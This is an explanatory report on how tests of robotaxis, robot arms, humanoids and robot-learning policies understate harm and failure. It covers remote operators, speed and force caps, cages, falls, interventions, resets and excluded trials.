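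Tesla's remote staff can do more, since the company allows them to drive its cars at up to 10 mph. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since 22 January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Getting stuck was a software failure that would not have led to a crash report if the operator had not then caused a collision. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

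Such cases are hard to find in the federal data. Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes, and for two of them it did not enter a remote operator in the field meant for one. Jang describes a related problem. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 crashes for cars with no operator therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, which a researcher could easily mistake for a picture of the whole industry.

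Analysts would most need to know how often remote staff step in, but no company publishes that figure. In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for it, and all seven refused. Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need* reports that Waymo did say improvements had "materially reduced" its requests for help, but Waymo disclosed neither the earlier rate nor the current one.

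Staffing sets a loose upper limit on how much remote help each car can get. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every worker were constantly busy, each car would get 1.4 minutes of attention per hour with the whole fleet on the road, or 2.8 minutes with half of it parked. So the workers can't be driving the cars or even watching them continuously, as a safety driver does. But every car could still get help with four 20-second requests an hour within the 1.4-minute limit, and each answer could conceal that the car would otherwise have stayed where it was.

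## What tests at reduced speed and force say about harm at full speed

When a driverless car fails, it is moving at normal speed. But many tests of robot arms and humanoids let the robot fail while limiting the harm, either by keeping its speed or force low or by fencing people out of its reach. To predict what the same robot would do without these limits, an analyst has to estimate how much harder it would hit and how much more often it would fail.

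### Caps, separation and cages

Factories protect people from robots in four main ways. In a reduced-speed mode, the control system monitors the robot's speed and stops the robot if it exceeds a limit. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the force and pressure of contact below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to track how close people are, and slows or stops the robot before they can reach it. A cage keeps people away from the robot so that it can run at full speed.

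The main industrial standard for these protections is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued in two parts in February 2025. ISO 10218-1 (2025) covers the robot itself. It has provisions for monitoring speed and for limiting stopping time and distance, and specifies how manufacturers must measure both. It also divides robots into two classes and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

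ISO 10218-2 (2025) covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the guards. Its annex on separation distances is binding, while its annex on contact limits is only informative. Neither part of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative robot", because only the whole application can qualify as collaborative. A robot that is harmless on contact when its gripper is empty may injure someone when it holds a knife.

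The contact limits come from the earlier ISO/TS 15066 (2016). ISO moved most of that document's requirements into the new standard, but its catalogue still lists the 2016 document as published and due for revision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO 10218-2 keeps the limits unchanged.

These limits mark the start of pain, not of injury. They are based largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification at least doubles the permitted values. A robot that stays under the limits probably won't hurt the people it touches, but passing the test doesn't show what would happen above them.

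### How energy, force and stopping distance grow

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit in ISO/TS 15066 from a simple model in which a robot with effective mass m_R, moving at speed v, hits a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the impact, and it depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the blow. A spring of stiffness k represents the flesh between them.

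When the spring is most compressed, the robot and the body part move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The spring then holds the kinetic energy that the two have lost:

E = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass.

A spring that pushes with force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(kμ).

If the robot's control system takes time t to react and the brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

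d = vt + v²/2a.

Suppose μ is 4 kg, k is 75,000 N/m, t is 0.3 seconds and a is 3 m/s². A laboratory tests the arm at 0.25 m/s, and its owner later runs it at 1.5 m/s.

| | 0.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the contact | 0.125 J | 4.5 J | 36 times |
| Peak force | 137 N | 822 N | 6 times |
| Stopping distance | 0.09 m | 0.83 m | about 10 times |

The robot's total kinetic energy, ½mv², also rises 36-fold.

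*SafePR* (2025) studies collisions with a parallel robot, whose arms jointly carry a single platform. It cites the ISO/TS 15066 force limits for contact with a hand, which are 140 N for sustained contact and 280 N for brief contact. The example arm stays just under both limits at 0.25 m/s but reaches almost three times the higher limit at 1.5 m/s.

Engineers can also learn very little about the brakes from the low-speed test. At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels only about 1 cm while braking and covers the rest of the stopping distance during the reaction time. If the brakes were half as strong, the arm would travel 1 cm farther, which an engineer might mistake for measurement error. At 1.5 m/s, the same weakness would add 37 cm.

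The reduced mass is 4 kg when a 4 kg robot arm hits a hand pinned against a table, because a body part that can't move away behaves like a very large mass. If the robot hit a forearm that was free to recoil, which ISO/TS 15066 treats as 2 kg, the reduced mass would be 1.3 kg. The peak force at 1.5 m/s would then be 474 N at the same stiffness. Multiplying the force measured on a free forearm by six will therefore underestimate the force on a trapped one.

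### Where the spring model breaks down

A soft cover can make the force rise much faster than the speed. Suppose the example arm has a 10 mm foam cover with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. At 0.25 m/s the foam compresses by less than 5 mm, and the peak force is only 47 N. If force were proportional to speed, the peak at 1.5 m/s would be six times as high, or 282 N. But the foam can absorb only 0.5 J before it is flat, and the collision at 1.5 m/s involves 4.5 J. The remaining 4 J goes into the flesh, and the peak force is about 775 N. The low-speed test mainly measures the effect of the foam, which has little effect on the peak force at full speed.

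The model also treats the robot as a coasting mass, but a real arm's motors may keep pushing after contact. This matters most when the arm traps someone against a wall or a table, where speed is a poor guide to severity. In *The “DLR Crash Report”* by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, a lightweight arm slowly pressed the clamped chest of a crash-test dummy inward by up to 12 mm, more than twice as far as in fast collisions with an unclamped dummy. When the researchers switched on collision detection, it quickly removed the pressure, which a speed cap alone would not have done.

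In *SafePR*, the robot ended ordinary collisions within 50 to 75 milliseconds in every experiment, but it took longer to release a clamped object when the contact force was higher. A faster robot can therefore clamp a person with more force and for longer.

The model fails for sharp tools because the damage depends on pressure as well as force. The same force causes ten times as much pressure on 0.1 cm² as on 1 cm². Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the contact area if pressure is the limit. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) note that the usual measures of impact force and head acceleration leave out bruises and cuts. A test with a blunt gripper is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the same arm would do holding a screwdriver, even at the same speed.

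Estimating the robot's effective mass is another source of error. ISO/TS 15066 uses half the mass of its moving parts, plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this formula was often too cautious but missed hazards in some postures. A capped test in one posture can therefore understate the force in another, whatever the speed.

### What crash tests at different speeds found

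The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the best-known experiments on speed. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) drove a 14 kg arm with an effective mass of about 4 kg into a crash-test dummy at five speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. All the injury measures for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range European car-safety testers rate safest. A volunteer then took blows of up to 2.7 m/s to the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 m/s to the head, without injury.

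The force on the dummy's head peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds. Switching on the arm's collision detection did not change the injury measures, because the motors could not remove energy that quickly. The spring model predicts this, since the force in the worked example peaks about 11 milliseconds after contact at any speed, long before a system with a 0.3-second reaction time could respond. In a hard collision, the stop function can only prevent what happens after the first impact.

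The researchers also tested industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg on a simplified dummy head. Heavier robots did not cause proportionally more harm. When the robot is much heavier than the head, the reduced mass levels off near the mass of the head, so being hit by a huge robot at walking pace is much like walking into a wall. A robot with an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90 percent of the maximum force. Speed mattered more, and the results for the heaviest robot allow a rough check of the scaling with speed.

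The head injury criterion, a standard measure in car testing, depends on the head's acceleration raised to the power of 2.5. In the spring model, acceleration is proportional to speed and the duration of the impact stays the same, so the criterion should grow as v^2.5. It should then rise by a factor of 1.84 between 2.9 and 3.7 m/s, and the measured values, 135 and 246, differ by a factor of 1.82. Two values are weak evidence, but they suggest that the scaling works for blunt blows to a head that is free to move. By the same rule, going from 0.25 to 1.5 m/s would raise the criterion 88-fold.

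A collision can score low on this criterion and still injure someone. Even at 3.7 m/s, the score corresponded to only a 3.6 percent chance of serious head injury. Yet the researchers' simulations suggested that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. The simulations used the highest bone stiffness reported in the literature, which could overstate the danger by a factor of two. Even so, a broken jaw is a plausible result of a collision that the criterion rates as very safe.

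The most vulnerable part of the body can also change with speed. In *The “DLR Crash Report”*, the researchers drove the 2,350 kg robot into the dummy's chest. The injury rating was very low at slower speeds, began to rise at 2.0 m/s and reached the highest category at 4.1 m/s. The dummy's trunk was too heavy to move out of the way quickly, so the robot crushed the chest. Head impacts at 3.2 m/s still rated very low by the head injury criterion. Someone who had tested only up to 1.5 m/s would have had little reason to expect the chest to be the greater concern.

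The fall after a collision may injure a person more than the collision itself. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes crash tests with service robots and personal mobility devices in which researchers predicted severe head injuries from such falls. If a slow robot only makes a dummy sway, the test provides no fall measurements from which to estimate injuries at full speed.

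Recent experiments support the link between speed and force but are hard to apply to people. In *SafePR*, a robot struck a pylon, and the peak force rose roughly in proportion to the speed of the platform. From this, *SafePR* estimates that the force would stay under 280 N even in clamping at speeds of 1.8 to 2.6 m/s, if the robot released the hand fast enough for the contact to count as brief. The worked example reaches 280 N at only 0.51 m/s. *SafePR* acknowledges that the pylon's mass and stiffness differ from those of a hand, so its estimated speeds are not a safe limit for people.

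*A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports an average impact of 50.5 N over eight repetitions near the arm's top speed and concludes that the arm is safe at that speed. It compares this with a calculated 575 N for a human palm strike at a similar speed, which implies about 5.4 m/s. In the spring model, even 0.1 kg hitting a hand at that speed would produce about 470 N. The measured force may be so much lower because the contact was much softer than a hand, or because the push-pull gauge missed a very short peak. The reported standard deviation of 5.55 N is also too large for eight readings with an average of 50.5 N and a maximum of 52.2 N. The result is therefore weak evidence that the arm would be safe near people.

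### Failures that appear only at speed

Impact experiments measure severity but not how often a robot hits someone, because the researchers aim it at the dummy on purpose. How often a robot fails also depends on its speed. If λᵢ(v) is the rate of failures of type i at speed v, and sᵢ(v) is the average harm they cause, the expected harm per hour is

H(v) = Σ λᵢ(v) sᵢ(v).

A test at a lower speed v₀ measures the failure rates λᵢ(v₀). Multiplying the harm it records by a severity factor gives, at best,

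Σ λᵢ(v₀) sᵢ(v),

which leaves out

Σ [λᵢ(v) − λᵢ(v₀)] sᵢ(v).

The omitted harm can easily exceed the harm that scaling captures. Suppose an arm bumps into someone twice in 1,000 hours when capped and ten times in 1,000 hours at full speed, because eight further contacts come from faults that never showed at low speed. Scaling the energy of the two recorded contacts by 36 leaves out the other eight. If the capped test recorded no contacts, multiplying by any severity factor would still give an estimate of zero harm.

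Robots fail more often at full speed partly because they have less time to see and react. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 7.5 cm before it starts to brake, and one moving at 1.5 m/s travels 45 cm. If a hand enters the arm's path 20 cm ahead, the slower arm stops in time, but the faster arm hits the hand before it starts to brake.

An arm also follows its planned path less accurately when it moves faster. If its position lags 20 milliseconds behind its command, the error is 5 mm at the lower speed and 30 mm at the higher one. A gripper with 10 mm of clearance on either side of a glass could pass the slow test every time and knock the glass over at full speed.

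Grasps can fail just as suddenly. Suppose a gripper holds a 1 kg object by friction and can resist 10.5 N before the object slips. Supporting the object's weight takes 9.8 N. Moving it around a horizontal curve with a radius of half a metre adds a sideways force that grows with the square of the speed. At 0.25 m/s the combined force is still 9.8 N, but at 1.5 m/s it is 10.8 N and the object slips. Thousands of slow trials would show no slips, and multiplying that zero rate to estimate failures at full speed would still give zero.

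The arm also does more work per hour at higher speed. If it completes six times as many motions per hour and fails equally often per motion, its hourly failure rate rises sixfold. The analyst should therefore state whether a failure rate is per hour or per task.

Some failures may become less common as speed rises. A walking robot that moves very slowly, for example, may spend longer on one foot with each step and so have more time to lose its balance. Raising the speed limit in stages can show whether each kind of failure becomes more or less common, but a failure may still appear at one stage without any sign of it at the stage below.

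### Why a walking cap does not limit a fall

Speed caps protect people less well from legged robots, because much of the energy of a fall comes from gravity. A 50 kg humanoid has 1.6 J of kinetic energy when walking at 0.25 m/s and 56 J at 1.5 m/s. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, toppling over releases about 440 J at either speed.

If a robot of height L topples like a stiff, uniform pole, the top of its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a robot 1.8 m tall, that is 7.3 m/s, well above the fastest impact in the DLR tests. A real humanoid may change this result by bending its knees or putting out its arms, but limiting its walking speed would make little difference.

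Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure for a robot arm, can make a standing humanoid fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Unlike ordinary machines, which are safe without power, a standing humanoid is safe only as long as its balance software keeps working. Stopping it abruptly with the power on can also make it fall. If one foot is in the air when the stop command arrives, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

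Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two workstations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. They cut its communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. Twelve trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22 percent. They left tests of how stopping distance varies with speed to a later study, so the results don't show whether a faster robot would stop as reliably.

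The long stopping time also makes separation monitoring difficult. A standard formula for placing a light curtain, which detects people entering a cell, is

S = KT + C,

where S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard, K is a person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. For a walking person K is 1.6 m/s. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.76 metres before adding C. That is already more than the shorter side of their cell. If the radio link is as slow as its timeout allows, their figures add up to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance exceeds 2 metres. A robot walking toward the curtain would need more space still.

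*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely from its current position and motion. The monitor triggers a backup controller before a safe stop becomes impossible. These interventions could prevent falls, but they would also hide which runs would otherwise have ended in a fall, just as a cautious safety driver's takeovers censor crashes.

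A tether can also keep falls out of the record, and its rope can change how the robot walks. If the rope carries a fifth of the robot's weight, the friction available at the feet drops by a fifth, which could cause a slip. If it pulls the robot upright, it can hide poor balance. Zero falls under a gantry could therefore reflect good or bad walking, unless the laboratory also records when the rope went tight and how hard it pulled.

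Standards for such robots are still at an early stage. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but not their use in homes or public places. A second part, on installing such robots, is to follow.

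China is working on a broader set of rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write the standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading the robots' capabilities. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a week of public comment on proposals for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua, 2026). These are proposals to write standards, so they do not yet include a fall test that a laboratory could follow.

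### What happens inside a cage

A cage has the opposite effect to a speed cap. The robot moves at full speed and force, so the record can include faults that appear only at speed. But the cage keeps out anyone the robot would have hit, so those collisions are missing from the record.

To estimate how many people a caged robot arm would have hit without the cage, an analyst needs to know how often someone would have been in its way. Suppose the arm makes 20 unplanned swings in 1,000 hours, and each sweeps through a quarter of the space where a worker might stand. If a worker would be in that space a tenth of the time, the expected number of contacts is 20 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5 per 1,000 hours.

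That calculation assumes that the worker's presence is unrelated to the robot's behaviour, which is doubtful because people tend to approach a machine when it jams, drops something or moves oddly. If a worker were nearby during 60 percent of the unplanned swings, we would expect 3 contacts per 1,000 hours, six times as many. Some workers would see the swing coming and step back, which would lower the number. The caged test doesn't measure either effect.

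Testing a robot in an empty cage also prevents failures that people cause, because nobody is there to block the camera, leave a tool on the table or reach for the same object as the robot. A robot that would mistake a gloved hand for a workpiece can work behind a fence for years without doing so.

By putting a dummy inside the cage, as in the DLR tests, a laboratory can measure full-speed impacts without endangering anyone. It can combine these measurements with the rate of unplanned swings in ordinary caged operation, but to estimate harm it also needs to know where people would stand and how they would move. Watching people work beside a speed-limited robot can help, though they may stand closer to a slow arm than to a fast one.

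## Interventions, resets and stops in robot-learning experiments

In robot-learning experiments, the person holding the emergency stop usually also sets out the objects, times each trial, judges whether the robot succeeded and puts everything back afterwards. How the person does any of these jobs can change the measured success rate, often in ways that readers can't tell from the published percentage.

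### Where a person can change the result

Robot-learning researchers test policies, which are trained programs that turn camera images and an instruction into motions. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which an evaluator puts the robot and the objects in a starting state, lets the policy control the robot for a fixed number of steps (a "rollout"), labels the result a success or a failure, and resets the scene for the next trial.

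| Stage | What normally happens | How a person can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The evaluator places the robot and objects | Choosing easier positions |
| Rollout | The policy controls the robot | Nudging an object, pressing the emergency stop before a collision, or restarting after a hardware fault |
| Time limit | The trial ends after a set time or number of steps | Letting a promising attempt run on, or ending a hopeless one early |
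| Success judgement | A person or a program labels the trial | Accepting a sloppy result, or leaving the trial out |
| Reset | The robot and objects return to a starting state | Replacing broken objects and clearing up what the last failure left behind |

Small differences in the starting state can change results a great deal. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed in all 8 trials from the same positions. Because the researchers had kept the positions constant, they could tell that something else in the room had changed.

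A trial that reaches its time limit is censored, because the robot might have succeeded with more time. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested an AI agent on a robot benchmark. No attempt at two of the longer tasks succeeded within 3,000 steps. With a limit of 5,000 steps, the agent and a robot policy called π0.5 together completed one of those tasks in 3 of 20 attempts.

Stopping early can also hide a success. In the same study, the agent ended 49 attempts before the limit while controlling the robot directly. The robot then held still until the benchmark's server scored each attempt, and 6 of the 49 were successes.

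People who watch a whole trial may still disagree about whether the robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of their group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called this a failure and one called it a success.

*PACER* (2026), which trains a robot to take computers apart, lists four ways a trial can end: the policy signals that it has finished, the operator stops it by hand, time runs out, or the robot does something unsafe. The operator then gives the trial one of five labels. Readers need a count of the endings as well as the labels to know how many trials people cut short.

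Software can also end a trial. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot policies written by AI agents, looked for the check that ended each failed or partial attempt. A safety guard or joint limit ended some attempts, and limits that the agent had written into its own policy ended others. One policy stopped trying to push a T-shaped block while it still had more than half of its steps left. Without this breakdown, readers could not tell whether a robot had tried and failed or the software had stopped it.

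### Help during training and help during a test

In human-in-the-loop learning, a person watches the robot practise and takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. The learning program stores the correction, and the policy learns to imitate it or learns which actions lead to success. These interventions are useful data during training, but during an evaluation they change the score, because the trial no longer measures what the policy can do alone.

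Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as closing a bin, plugging in a USB stick and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. They found that operators who stepped in at every small mistake made the policy too reliant on help. They therefore wrote a protocol that tells operators when to hold back:

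1. For the first three to five attempts, take over fully and complete the task.
2. If the robot later goes badly off course, do not intervene. Let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same point, intervene earlier on the next attempt, where the error first begins.
4. After five failed attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task once.

Operators could safely wait because software kept the arm within a fixed region. Zhao, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can follow the protocol strictly in practice, but they call it a useful guideline.

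The protocol makes interventions a poor measure of failure during training. The researchers report an intervention ratio, the share of steps under human control. If the operator follows the second rule and does not intervene, a robot that spends a whole attempt moving away from the bin adds no human-controlled steps to this ratio. A safety driver has the opposite instruction, to step in when danger looks close.

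The quality of the help also matters. Zhao, Jin and colleagues trained policies separately with a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average for the block-pushing task, and an unskilled one, who needed 125. Their own method, which relies less on imitation where people act inconsistently, reached about 74 percent success. A method that only imitates people averaged 63 percent and went as low as 40 percent. This comparison rests on only two training runs per method. Poor corrections are common. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight participants were less efficient when correcting a robot than when demonstrating a task from the start.

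Zhao, Jin and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the robot completes it without help. They say earlier work counted successes whether or not a person had intervened.

*π0.7* (2026), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes training a general-purpose policy on recordings of earlier evaluations. A version trained without them performed worse. A laboratory that trains on its own evaluations needs to mark which trials a person stopped or helped, both for scoring and for the next round of training.

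### Stopping rules in nine reports

Five more reports show how differently laboratories and companies handle stops and help. *EndoRSI* (2026) tests a robot that steers an endoscope through tissue specimens. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) covers industrial robot arms. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, covers a humanoid that packs boxes on a moving conveyor. Dyna Robotics (2025) announced a pair of napkin-folding arms in a press release. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes a livestreamed test by the Chinese company AgiBot.

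The table compares these five with four of the papers described above. The selection criteria were that a report dates from 2025 or 2026, describes physical robots and gives at least one rule or claim about stops, help, resets or excluded trials. These criteria favour careful authors and companies with something to advertise, so the table can't show how common any practice is. A dash means the table lists no rule, though the source may state one elsewhere.

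| Report | Trials | What ends a trial | Emergency stops and human help | Reset | Excluded trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 per policy and task | Limit of 70 to 100 steps | System calls a person if it cannot recover | Automatic | Trials with motor failures, which it runs again |
| Zhao, Jin and colleagues | 15 per method and task in the final tests | Success, or a limit of 90 to 200 steps | Any help rules out a success | – | – |
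| *PACER* | – | Policy's own signal, manual stop, time limit or unsafe behaviour | Operator labels the trial after any ending | Before every trial | – |
| *π0.7* | 30 by human operators, for comparison | Time limit | – | Shirt starts flat on the table | – |
| *EndoRSI* | 84 | – | Emergency stops count as failures | – | Two checks before the test |
| *Cortex 2.0* | – | – | Counts interventions after collisions, deadlocks and unrecoverable scenes | Back to the last recoverable state | – |
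| *Habilis-β* | One hour of continuous work per model | Success, time limit or operator's stop | Time-outs and operator's stops both count as interventions | After every intervention | – |
| Dyna Robotics | More than 24 hours of work | – | Claims no human intervention | – | – |
| TechSpot on AgiBot | 1,730 tasks in 24 hours | – | Not specified | – | – |

These rules can score the same event differently. If an arm presses hard against the edge of a sink and the operator hits the emergency stop, the trial counts as a failure under *EndoRSI*'s rule and as an intervention under *Habilis-β*'s. If the motors cut out first, AutoEval discards the trial and runs it again, so the event never affects the success rate.

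*EndoRSI* reports its emergency stops unusually clearly. Of its 84 trials, 34 failed, including 3 that ended in an emergency stop. The paper also reports two movement checks that ended in emergency stops before the experiment and did not count as trials. Its best policy succeeded in 21 of 21 trials. Counting both checks as trials of that policy would have lowered its score to 21 of 23, or 91 percent. Leaving them out is reasonable because they were not trials, but readers can judge this only because the paper mentions them.

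### What the best-practice guidance asks authors to disclose

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, wrote their guidance because many papers gave a success rate and little else. They ask authors to report:

- what counts as success, for the whole task and for each part of it
- how many trials they ran in each condition
- when they ran them, and whether they alternated between policies or tested each in a separate session
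- the starting states, and how these relate to the ones in training

They also ask for a statistical analysis and a description of common and surprising failures. They recommend that evaluators not know which policy is running, and that one person write the success criteria and another apply them.

The evaluator should also fill in a rubric of yes-or-no questions during each trial. In the pancake-flipping example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one question is whether the robot collided with anything. One policy did so in 2 of 17 trials, which a success rate alone would not show. *π0.7* includes some checks of this kind in its scoring. For example, a robot that drives through a doorway earns a point for not bumping into it, and a folded box counts as a success only if it has no major damage. By contrast, a sample report from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, on placing an energy bar on a tray,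 states that collisions with other items did not count as failures. Either choice is acceptable if authors state it.

The disclosure list does not include interventions, emergency stops or excluded trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe success rate as the percentage of "autonomous runs" that succeeded. An author could exclude a run that a person had stopped, as no longer autonomous, and still report everything on the list.

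In small experiments, a few missing trials can change the conclusion. The best pancake policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and the next best in 11 of 17 (65 percent). Suppose an evaluator had stopped three more trials of the better policy and excluded them from the results. Counting them as failures would lower its score to 15 of 21 (71 percent) and remove most of its lead. Authors could rule this out by reporting how many trials they started, how many they stopped or excluded, and why.

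A reader can sometimes use the trial count to check a percentage. In the human comparison for *π0.7*, ten experienced operators each tried three times to fold a shirt by remote control, on a type of robot they had never used for this task. The report gives their success rate as 80.6 percent, close to the policy's 80 percent. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6 percent. Someone may have repeated a trial, since 25 successes in 31 trials would fit, or the researchers may have averaged the results differently. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison, but a list of all attempts would explain it.

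### What automated evaluation still hides

AutoEval replaces most of the evaluator's work with software. Zhou and colleagues built test stations around small robot arms that open and close a drawer, move a toy eggplant between a sink and a basket, or fold a cloth. A trained model classifies each trial as a success or failure from the final camera image. A second program, usually also trained, then undoes what the robot did. If this reset fails several times in a row or the motors won't restart, the system messages a person on call.

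In one 24-hour test, a station ran about 850 trials and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took three minutes of human work in total, compared with about 16 hours for manual evaluation. The station would also have to wait for help. If people took 30 minutes to respond by day and eight hours at night, it would run for about 19 of the 24 hours.

AutoEval's results were close to those of human evaluators, with an average correlation of 0.942. The largest gap was on the cloth task, where AutoEval recorded 12 successes in 50 trials for one policy and human evaluators 3 in 50. The two sets of trials were separate, so chance may explain part of the gap.

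The three interventions measure how much human labour the station needed, but they are weak evidence of how often the robots failed. A policy could fail hundreds of times without anyone being called, as long as the software could reset the scene. AutoEval also restarts failed motors automatically, and those restarts do not count as interventions.

AutoEval leaves trials with motor failures out of its results and runs them again. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of the eggplant task and found that many involved motor failures, which they attribute to harsh contact with the scene. Repeating a trial is sensible if a worn cable caused the fault, but if the policy caused it by pressing too hard, leaving the trial out hides the policy's failure. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of the 50 trials that count, and another 15 end in motor failure. Its reported success rate is 80 percent, but it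 succeeded in only 62 percent of the trials it started. A gentler policy with no motor failures could have the same reported rate. AutoEval reports how often the motors restarted, so its users could publish that number with the success rate.

The station's other protections limit what can go wrong. Software keeps the arm inside a boundary and caps the effort of its joints. The researchers taped down the drawer and the cloth and covered part of the sink area with plastic wrap so that the gripper would not jam. After about eight hours of continuous work, the motors overheated and the scores began to drift, so the station now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. The pause makes results easier to compare, but it also removes evidence of how the arm performs when hot.

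Automatic scoring also adds errors. In 3 of the 50 trials that the researchers examined, the reset failed and the system wrongly recorded a success. This can happen if the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous trial, because the final image then looks right whatever the robot does. The model scores only the final image, so it would give the same label whether the robot closed a drawer gently or slammed it.

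### What a reset after every failure hides

Suppose a robot arm puts mugs on a shelf. From a tidy start, it succeeds in 90 percent of attempts. When it fails, it leaves a mug in the way, and the next attempt succeeds only 40 percent of the time. A successful attempt also clears the obstacle.

If a researcher resets the scene after every failure, the arm fails about 10 times in 100 attempts. If nobody resets it, the long-run success rate s must satisfy

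s = 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s),

which gives 80 percent. The arm then fails 20 times in 100 attempts. Eight of these failures follow a success, and the other 12 follow another failure. With resets, the arm never has to work around its own mess, so the test can't show that one error leads to the next or that most attempts at recovery fail.

Resets can also hide damage. If a robot fails to pick up a mug in 10 of 100 attempts and breaks the mug in two of those failures, the researcher replaces two mugs. The success rate is still 90 percent, because a broken mug counts the same as one that the robot failed to pick up.

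Success in undisturbed trials can reveal little about how well a robot recovers. In a test on a real robot, Zhao, Jin and colleagues moved a bin just as the gripper was approaching the lid. A policy trained only by imitation closed the bin in 93 percent of undisturbed trials but only 7 percent of disturbed ones. The researchers' own method fell only from 100 to 93 percent. With 15 trials per condition these rates are rough, but chance can't explain a difference that large. The undisturbed trials alone would have made the two policies look about equally good.

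*Habilis-β* criticises the usual practice of testing single attempts from carefully prepared starting states, because it hides the small errors that build up when a robot repeats a task. In the paper's tests, each policy worked for an hour, and after a success the next attempt started from whatever state the last one had left. The paper's own policy completed 124 tasks and needed about 26 interventions, or one every 2.3 minutes. The older π0.5 policy completed 19 tasks with standard training, and 79 when trained on unstructured practice and on recordings of people repeating the task without a break. This suggests that continuous work needs skills that separate attempts don't teach, though the added practice may account for some of the gain.

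Even this test reset the robot after each intervention, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a time-out. An operator also shuffled the supply bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. A weak policy therefore tends to get more help with difficult piles than a strong one. These rules are public, so readers can allow for them.

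*Cortex 2.0* preserves more of a failure's effects on the rest of the trial. After an unrecoverable failure, a person gives the least help that lets the robot continue from the last state it could have recovered from. For example, a robot that packs three items and drops the fourth does not start over. The rule depends on the operator's judgement, because removing one extra object could make the rest of the task easier.

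Resets are still useful because without them, one early mistake could spoil the rest of a session, and two policies would soon be tested on different scenes. Researchers should reset after every trial when comparing how well policies grasp, but not when measuring how long a robot can work alone.

### Claims of long runs without help

Dyna Robotics says its DYNA-1 policy folded napkins for more than 24 hours "with zero human intervention". SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an internal test with more than 700 napkins in 24 hours and accuracy above 99.4 percent. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports more than 850 napkins, 99.4 percent success and 60 percent of human speed. The two accounts could describe the same run or different ones.

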